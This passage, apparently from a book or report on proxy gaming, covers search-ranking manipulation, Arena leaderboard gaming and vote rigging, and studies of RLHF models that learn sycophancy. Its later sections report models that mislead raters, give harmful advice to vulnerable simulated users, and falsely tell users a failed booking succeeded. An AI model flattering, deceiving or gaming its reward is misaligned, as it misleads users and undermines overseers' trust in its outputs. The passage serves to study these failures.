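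The off-policy method doesn't fully solve the problem either. Its closest successor in language models is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that quality also rises and then falls under DPO. Training on real judgments still changes the probability of outputs that nobody has judged, and DPO includes no check on whether those outputs are good.

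The cheapest remedy would have been to show raters a few hundred of the collapsed captions and add their answers to the estimator's training data. The captioning team had ruled this out by design, because the project was meant to reuse old ratings. The 2025 fix suggests that the new ratings would have dealt with empty captions and periods. The next round of training might well have exposed another gap, and the team would have had to ask the raters again.

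## Gaming by the people and companies being ranked

Trial and error during training led the 2019 captioning model to a flaw in its reward model. People look for such flaws deliberately when their income depends on a score. Gaming a score means raising it without improving what its designers wanted to measure. Website owners have gamed search engines for as long as a high rank has brought in money, and companies that build chatbots now have a similar reason to look good on public leaderboards.

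### Links, clicks and the top of the page

Google's early advantage came from PageRank, a signal that scores a page by the number and importance of the links to it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google calls it a key innovation that separated Google from its competitors. Links are a good sign of quality as long as people add them because they find a page useful.

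The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the same case, describes a Google signal called Anchor, which was based partly on how many other pages linked to a page. Once links were worth money, advertisers built content farms, large websites full of useless pages, to get into the search results, attract visitors and show them ads. Google's engineers had to develop new signals to favor better pages. The company also drops signals that become less effective as the web changes.

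Google sometimes wanted site owners to respond to how it ranked sites. As phones became popular, it told them that it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches made on phones. An owner who redesigned a site only to raise its rank still made it easier to read on a phone. With Anchor, by contrast, a content farm could add links without helping any reader.

Clicks are even easier to fake than links. Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience. Internal slides reproduced in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* say that ranking by what people want to click would promote clickbait and pornography and push down official pages, but also that this objective is close to Google's real goal. The slides recommend predicting clicks, boosting the results that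 people are likely to click, and then patching the problems, and they add, "We have done this for years." So Google did rely heavily on predicted clicks, and Nayak's statement is accurate only if "simply" means "without the patches".

Clicks can mislead even when nobody is cheating. An early Google signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Nayak's example was the query "currency conversion". Suppose two converters are equally good, and people click whichever is first 30% of the time and whichever is second 15% of the time. The signal makes the first site look twice as good, so it stays first and keeps getting more clicks. A Google engineer fixed this by taking position into account, as YouTube does for videos.

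Position bias also prolongs the benefits of gaming. A site that reaches the top with fake links will start to collect real clicks, which make it seem to belong there. If the ranking system corrected for position bias, the site would have to attract more clicks than an ordinary page gets in first place in order to stay there.

### Google's training on its raters' scores

Google's engineers also worked toward a score, the IS score. They used it to develop ranking signals and decide which changes to launch, and they trained systems on the raters' judgments used to calculate it.

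Sullivan said publicly that ratings don't directly affect a page's rank. A practical reason is that raters could never keep up with Google's hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages. But Google did use ratings to train several of the systems that rank those pages.

| Component | What it does | How Google used the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Counts clicks on each page for each query over 13 months | Set its parameters to maximize the IS ratings of the results |
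| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages | Fine-tuned it on IS ratings |
| DeepRank | Ranks pages with the BERT language model | Fine-tuned it on IS ratings |
| RankEmbedBERT | Finds pages that match a query's meaning, even if they lack some of its words | Trained it on ratings as well as click logs |

Oard lists two more components, QBST and Term Weighting, that Google fitted into its rankings using rating data. According to the court's 2025 opinion, the two main sources of data for the RankEmbed models are raters' scores and search logs. Google has also changed its public description of the ratings. According to Haynes's *What we know about Google's quality raters*, Google added to the raters' manual in July 2022 that ratings help improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

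Training on careful human judgments is fine, but it becomes a problem when Google uses the same kind of judgment to compare itself with a competitor that did not train on it. At the trial, Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, reported that Google led Bing by 3.9 points on IS4@5, the version of the score for the top five positions. Oard objected that Google had been "teaching to the test" and that its real lead was smaller.

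Google's raters tend to undervalue fresh results. Suppose that, for a query about a news story, they give last year's article 70 points and yesterday's article 60, although most searchers would prefer yesterday's. A component fine-tuned on such ratings would learn to put last year's article first, while Bing, which doesn't train on them, would put yesterday's first. Google's top result would then score 10 points higher than Bing's, even though it would serve users worse.

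Google withheld the test queries from its engineers. That doesn't help with this problem, because the raters who score those queries follow the same manual as the raters whose ratings went into training, and probably have the same habits.

Nayak defended the score for Google in more general terms, testifying that an improvement in IS may not satisfy every user, but that the score appears to be "well correlated with helpfulness to users at large". Google's other checks, including live experiments and a separate measure of freshness, are a better answer to Oard than the correlation, because the captioning estimator's predictions also correlated with people's judgments until a policy was trained to maximize them.

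Oard doesn't estimate in his slides how much of Google's lead came from teaching to the test, and a smaller lead suited the government's case. The British consumers who compared the two search engines in July 2019 hadn't helped train Google's systems, and they still preferred Google much more often than Bing. Google's lead was therefore real, but the comparison can't show how much the IS score exaggerated it. In the 2021 internal document that calls the score an approximation, Google also instructs its staff to look for "real user value" and to support it with other metrics.

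### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbots have a public score that search engines never had. Arena, which began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, lets anyone type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that people had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026.

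Small differences in score separate the top models on Arena. In mid-November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points, an older Gemini model had 1522, and the model in twentieth place had 1487. On Arena's chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, and a 4-point lead means winning 50.6%. A company that can gain even 10 points without improving its model may climb several places.

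Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies enter unreleased models under anonymous names, see the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 43 such variants, with 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had four private variants there for the study.

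Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. With about a thousand votes, a model's score typically has a standard error of about 10 points, so the highest of 27 such scores will on average be two standard errors, or about 20 points, too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them.

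Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so there is no evidence that the copies differ. That is correct, but the practice still works because a company can keep whichever score was higher by chance. A stronger reply is that the advantage fades, because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Its own analysis put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

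The study's simulation gave much larger gains, but it is a weak part of the paper. In one place the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points from testing 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators object that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. But real variants do differ. Two versions of a larger model that Cohere entered, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, and more votes won't remove any part of that gap that is real.

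The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether it is good to choose the model voters like best. Arena thinks it is, because it believes a benchmark should help companies find their best model. The organization, then called LMArena, wrote that when testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is fair if votes measure usefulness well. Otherwise, choosing the most popular of 27 variants will favor whatever voters overrate, because it is best-of-n selection with the voters as the reward model.

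In April 2025, for example, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that had taken second place on Arena's leaderboard, which was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

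Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the main point. If companies can test dozens of models and hide all the scores but the best, the leaderboard gives them a strong incentive to do so.

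Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human votes. The uneven benefits are still suspicious, because training that improved the model in general should have helped on other tasks too.

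### Correcting for length and style

Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so a developer can gain points by training a model to produce them. Arena's operators responded by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γ × s)).

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and γ is the average effect of that difference on votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes because of it. Without the correction, the formula puts the wordier model 70 points ahead, almost twice the distance between first and twentieth place in November 2026. If γ × s is 0.41, the correction removes the whole advantage and the models tie.

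This correction removes the reward for length on average, but it takes away credit the model deserves when a longer answer is better because it includes something the shorter one left out. It also covers only the features the operators have thought to measure. The effect of style also varies between uses. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators noticed in August 2025 that style had a different effect on answers from search-based models, and went back to the plain formula for that leaderboard while they studied it.

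In May 2026 Arena found a position bias in its own votes. It had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and in those comparisons the model on the left had an advantage. So did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. Google's engineer had corrected the "currency conversion" signal for much the same reason, but Arena could spot its bias more easily because which model went on the left was random. In search, better pages tend to be higher up, which makes it harder to separate the effects of position and quality.

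### Rigged votes and hostile users

A company or its supporters could also try to cast dishonest votes for its model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this in a simulated copy of the leaderboard. The researchers could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, so hiding the models' names did little to stop someone from voting for a favorite. Roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking if the site had no defenses, although the leading models had between about 14,000 and 78,000 votes each. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) needed only hundreds in its own simulation, because votes on other models also affect a model's rank.

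The operators worked on defenses with the first study's researchers. The site already limited how fast people could vote and tried to block bots, and it was adding logins. The operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard. In September 2025 they began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. These studies show that the leaderboard was vulnerable in principle, but the evidence of what companies actually did comes from the private variants.

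Other users don't care about rankings and want to make a chatbot misbehave. In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversation, on Twitter. Users bombarded it with racist and sexist messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Learning was only part of the problem, because users had discovered that Tay would repeat what they told it to, and some of its worst posts were produced this way.

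Meta was better prepared when it released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and invited the public to rate its replies. The chatbot didn't learn from conversations immediately. Meta collected them for later training, which left time to filter them. Da Ju and colleagues at Meta also studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. They found that assessing a user's behavior across many messages worked better than judging each message separately. Someone who approves of abusive replies once will probably do so again, so a developer can discount all of that person's ratings. Arena's filter for abnormal voters works on a similar principle.

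Such filters matter most for unusual topics. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has only 20 honest ones about some obscure subject, and the accurate answer won 16 of them. If 50 trolls vote for the other answer, the accurate one wins only 16 of 70, or 23%. A reward model fitted to this data may learn the wrong preference on that subject. The trolls' votes make up about 0.05% of the dataset, so the model's overall accuracy would barely change, and a developer who checked only that number would miss the problem.

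### The leaderboard in 2026

Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies enter several unreleased variants, tells them the results privately and shares conversation data with them. But a company that puts a model on the leaderboard before releasing it must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be tested again. A privately tested model's score also stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem and with lucky scores, but a company can still pick the variant voters like best and release it.

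Arena has started to count behavior as well as votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. One signal, Steerability, originally measured the share of mistakes a model fixed right after the user pointed them out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, although the second caused far less trouble. A model that never needed correcting earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September 2026, and two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in its measure of how models recover from failed computer commands. Training a model on the original signals would have rewarded it for making mistakes that were easy to fix.

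In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks whether models take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or report unfinished tasks as finished. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena, when announcing the index, argued that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Using real sessions should help, but developers can still train toward the index. A developer that trains a model to hide unfinished tasks better could score as well as one that trains it to finish them.

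Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. It sells detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. This raises an obvious worry about favoritism. Customers also benefit even if the rankings are perfectly fair, because the analysis can show them what voters like and where their models are losing points.

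Website owners could read the raters' manual, but they could not submit a page and get back its IS score. They had to change the page, wait for Google to visit it again and guess from their traffic whether the change had helped. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can enter many variants at once, read the conversations in which they lost and train the next version on what it learns. Optimizing a product directly against the score used to judge it was not new, since Google had used raters' scores in a similar way on its own ranking systems, but a chatbot developer can change the answers themselves, not just their order.

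That also makes gaming harder to undo. Google could push content farms' pages down for everyone who searched by replacing a signal they had exploited. Arena can correct its scores for length, but a chatbot trained to write long answers keeps writing them for all its users until the developer retrains it.

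## Models that learn to please or mislead the people who rate them

Companies game leaderboards on purpose, but a chatbot can also learn to exploit its raters without anyone intending it. If raters approve of answers that don't deserve it, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will still push the policy toward those answers. People eventually reject the outputs of a policy that over-optimizes a faulty reward model, but they keep approving when the error is in their own judgment.

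### OpenAI's copying summarizer

OpenAI ran into this problem in its first work on training language models with human comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers hired through Scale AI read a text with four outputs and picked the best one. The reward model used a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance of picking an output with score r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r for all four outputs. If one output scores 1 and the others score 0, labelers should pick it about 48% of the time.

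This worked well for simple matters of style. With only 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to write descriptions that labelers preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons for summaries. They kept collecting them as the policy changed and refitted the reward model 19 times, so an outdated reward model was probably not the main problem.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
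|---|---|---|
| Labelers preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred it to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |

The policy had mostly learned to copy sentences, and labelers liked its summaries slightly less than those produced by copying the opening of every text. Copied sentences are usually accurate, while a model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate in only 8 of 30 cases for Reddit posts and 19 of 30 for news. The instructions told labelers to penalize invented information and did not mention copying.

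Labelers preferred mostly copied text to summaries that people had written 96% of the time, and accuracy doesn't explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, since this is a quick way to confirm accuracy. A year later, better-supervised labelers preferred OpenAI's best summaries to those by Reddit users about 70% of the time, which makes the earlier 96% look suspicious.

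The agreement figures also suggest that the labelers shared a shortcut. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other on the best output 46% of the time, but with the researchers only 38% of the time. If the labelers had only been less careful, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, as they did when judging how cheerful a text was. The margins of error are wide, so this evidence is weak.

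More labels of the same kind can't fix a shortcut that labelers share. Suppose labelers choose a copied summary over a better paraphrase 70% of the time, while careful readers would do so 40% of the time. As the developer collects more labels, the reward model's scores will converge to a gap of 0.85 in favor of the copy, although the careful readers' choices imply 0.41 in favor of the paraphrase. By contrast, a few new ratings would have exposed the captioning model's empty captions.

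Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best one. They had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy. They also blamed continuous labeling, because the reward model might already have trained on a labeler's poor work by the time they noticed it. For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues held office hours and video calls about disagreements and fired the lowest-performing labelers. This worked for summaries because the researchers could read a short post and judge the summary themselves.

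Another of the project's failures came from a coding error that good labelers could not have prevented. The error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favored whatever labelers disliked most while keeping the text fluent. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only text of that kind. The researchers were asleep at the time, and later suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop an assembly line.

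### Recommenders that could change their users

The summarizer exploited habits its labelers already had. But a recommender serves the same people every day, and some researchers worried that it might raise its score by changing its users.

A system rewarded for predicting clicks can score higher by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning systems change their audience in this way. Ordinary training often avoids this because the system gets no credit for the later effects of a recommendation. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

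The researchers' simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating now, but having cooperated on the previous move earns a full point more than having defected. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 and constant defection averages −0.5. A learner that considers only the current move's reward should defect, and the basic learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often took over even though the reward was unchanged, because learners that had cooperated earlier scored higher and were copied more often.

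In a simulated news site, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner and also changed readers' interests faster and further. The training method increased these changes only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. They tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, which worked in simple tests but failed on the news site.

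The experiment's site was designed so that showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, so the experiment can't show that real readers change this way. It does show that changing the training procedure can bring out an incentive even when the objective stays the same. A company that tests several recommenders and keeps the one with the best retention may be selecting in a similar way, even if each recommender only predicts clicks.

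Recommenders might also push people to extremes even when this brings no benefit to the system. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyzes this mathematically. If someone slightly prefers football to politics, an accurate system shows more football. If seeing football increases the person's interest in it, the system then shows still more. In this analysis, a perfectly accurate recommender often reaches the extreme quickly, while random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items slow the process. This is difficult to test on real people because nobody can observe their interests directly.

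*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measured the problem, again with simulated users. An ordinary recommender's choices scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they started with. A version with a penalty for shifting users' tastes scored 5.28 by their final tastes and 6.21 by their initial ones. The penalty therefore reduced measured engagement somewhat, but avoided recommendations that users would not originally have wanted.

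The evidence from real products is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarization. On X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative within seven weeks. Their study doesn't show that changing opinions improved the algorithm's performance, so the effect that concerned Krueger and colleagues has still been shown only in simulations.

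### What preference data rewards in chat

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear because its training rewarded approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for this tendency. (This Sharma did not work on the captioning paper.) In one example, GPT-4 correctly answered that China was the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this without giving a reason, it apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

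To see whether human judgments encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

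Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers. But a policy can get slightly more reward by agreeing with the user in almost every answer.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with each one to answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look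 anything up, and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably fool them less often.

The crowdworkers were also judging somebody else's misconception. In a chatbot, the user who presses thumbs-up may be the one who holds the misconception, and so has more reason to like hearing that it is true.

### Whether RLHF makes raters easier to fool

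Raters can err by preferring answers that agree with them or by failing to notice that an answer is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people made the second mistake before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output, counting only problems that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

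| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from Arena users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, from human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, from the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. After the model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers in the reading task, more than they would have by guessing at random. In the programming task, the trained model often wrote code that was hard to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

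In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible during training. The software cut passages of about 5,000 tokens down to fewer than 500, which left about 87% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passage. In their replication, the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

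When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened passages, RLHF barely improved accuracy but didn't lower it. They did not repeat the study with people, and they tested only the version whose reward came from Arena preferences. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check an answer against its source.

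The original study is good evidence that people found these models harder to judge after training. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal RLHF, where a policy can usually raise its score by being right. Its results apply best where neither the policy nor the grader can find out the truth, since arguing more convincingly is then one of the few ways to score higher.

### Training on users' own reactions

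A paid labeler is anonymous to the policy, so the policy can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would lead a model to treat vulnerable people differently.

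The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and language models played the users. In one setting, the simulated users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and encouraged the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

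Ordinary testing can easily miss this. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model after this training, and reading more answers to the test questions wouldn't have helped, because the questions didn't resemble those users' messages.

Williams and colleagues also had trouble fixing the problem. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data had little effect on the harmful advice. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded. When a second model removed conversations with harmful behavior from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

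The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, so the study can't estimate how common such users are. It shows that a policy can learn separate behavior for them even when there are few of them.

Meta has tested a similar method on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, that users of the Meta AI chatbot could add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these reactions, then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a mixture of predicted love reactions, helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

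| Weight on predicted love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The model that received them became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship advice and companionship. It also kept saying goodbye, sometimes several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely to have one in the training data. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been good.

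Meta's reward model had looked excellent before this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions. But none of those versions had been trained to earn love reactions, so no one could tell from that correlation what would happen when one was. People who gave more love reactions on their first day were also somewhat more likely to return in the second week, but that doesn't mean that getting people to give more of them would make them more likely to return.

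Han and colleagues chose the milder version as the better balance. Its cheerfulness may have a drawback they didn't measure. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained several models to sound warmer and found that the warmer models made more factual errors and agreed with users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also trained on its users' reactions, in a product that 500 million people used each week. It published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and, a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

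OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal, changed how the model handled memory of earlier chats, and included fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

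The update then went through the usual reviews. Its scores on OpenAI's test datasets were generally good, including on behavior, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the favorable user results, despite the testers' unease.

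- April 24: OpenAI starts releasing the update, on a Thursday, and finishes the next day.
- April 27: After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- April 28: OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- May 2: The company publishes its longer account.

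The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had underestimated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this error. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers in the training data, other users would probably do the same in the test. Oard had made much the same complaint about Google's IS score. Only the testers judged the model by another standard, and they had no numbers to support their judgment.

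OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The company first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, then in a second account described a combination of changes and called its assessment early. It has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block the launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

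In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce rewards for answers people soon regret. But rewarding a system for a user's satisfaction months later strengthens its incentive to change the user, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. For example, a chatbot could increase its reward by making users dependent on it, since dependent users may be very satisfied.

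### When people like bad advice

Controlled experiments support the idea that users reward flattery even when it worsens their judgment. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people giving advice did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so training a model on their ratings would have rewarded the more harmful answers.

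Anthropic found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when it analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations for *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. The study looked for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by enthusiastically confirming a user's theory that others were persecuting them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

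Users gave these potentially harmful conversations higher ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on the assistant's value judgments or sent a message it had written, and then regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly. Waiting until users have hindsight can therefore correct some ratings, but not those of people who never find out they were wrong. Anthropic's researchers judged from transcripts, so they couldn't confirm what happened to anyone afterward.

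### How much of sycophancy comes from human feedback

Human feedback doesn't fully explain why models agree with users. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models repeated users' political views more often, and that models with no RLHF did so about as much as models with a lot of it. A pretrained model has learned from text in which people often talk to those who agree with them, so it may agree with a user without any reward for approval.

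*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviors that earlier work often combined. The study tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the pretrained model to the final release. One test measured how far a claim in the prompt moved the model's answer, and another measured whether the model dropped its earlier answer when the user objected. The two behaviors have different origins. Dropping an answer was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every version with further training. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

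Some of the further-trained versions had learned only from example answers, before any training on preferences, which makes it hard to attribute the behavior to reward models alone. But developers often use existing chatbots to write example answers, so some of the behavior may have come from earlier models trained on human preferences.

Training against a reward model can even reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, and the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often than unselected ones. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, some kinds of sycophancy increased. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input made it select less sycophantic answers without new human labels.

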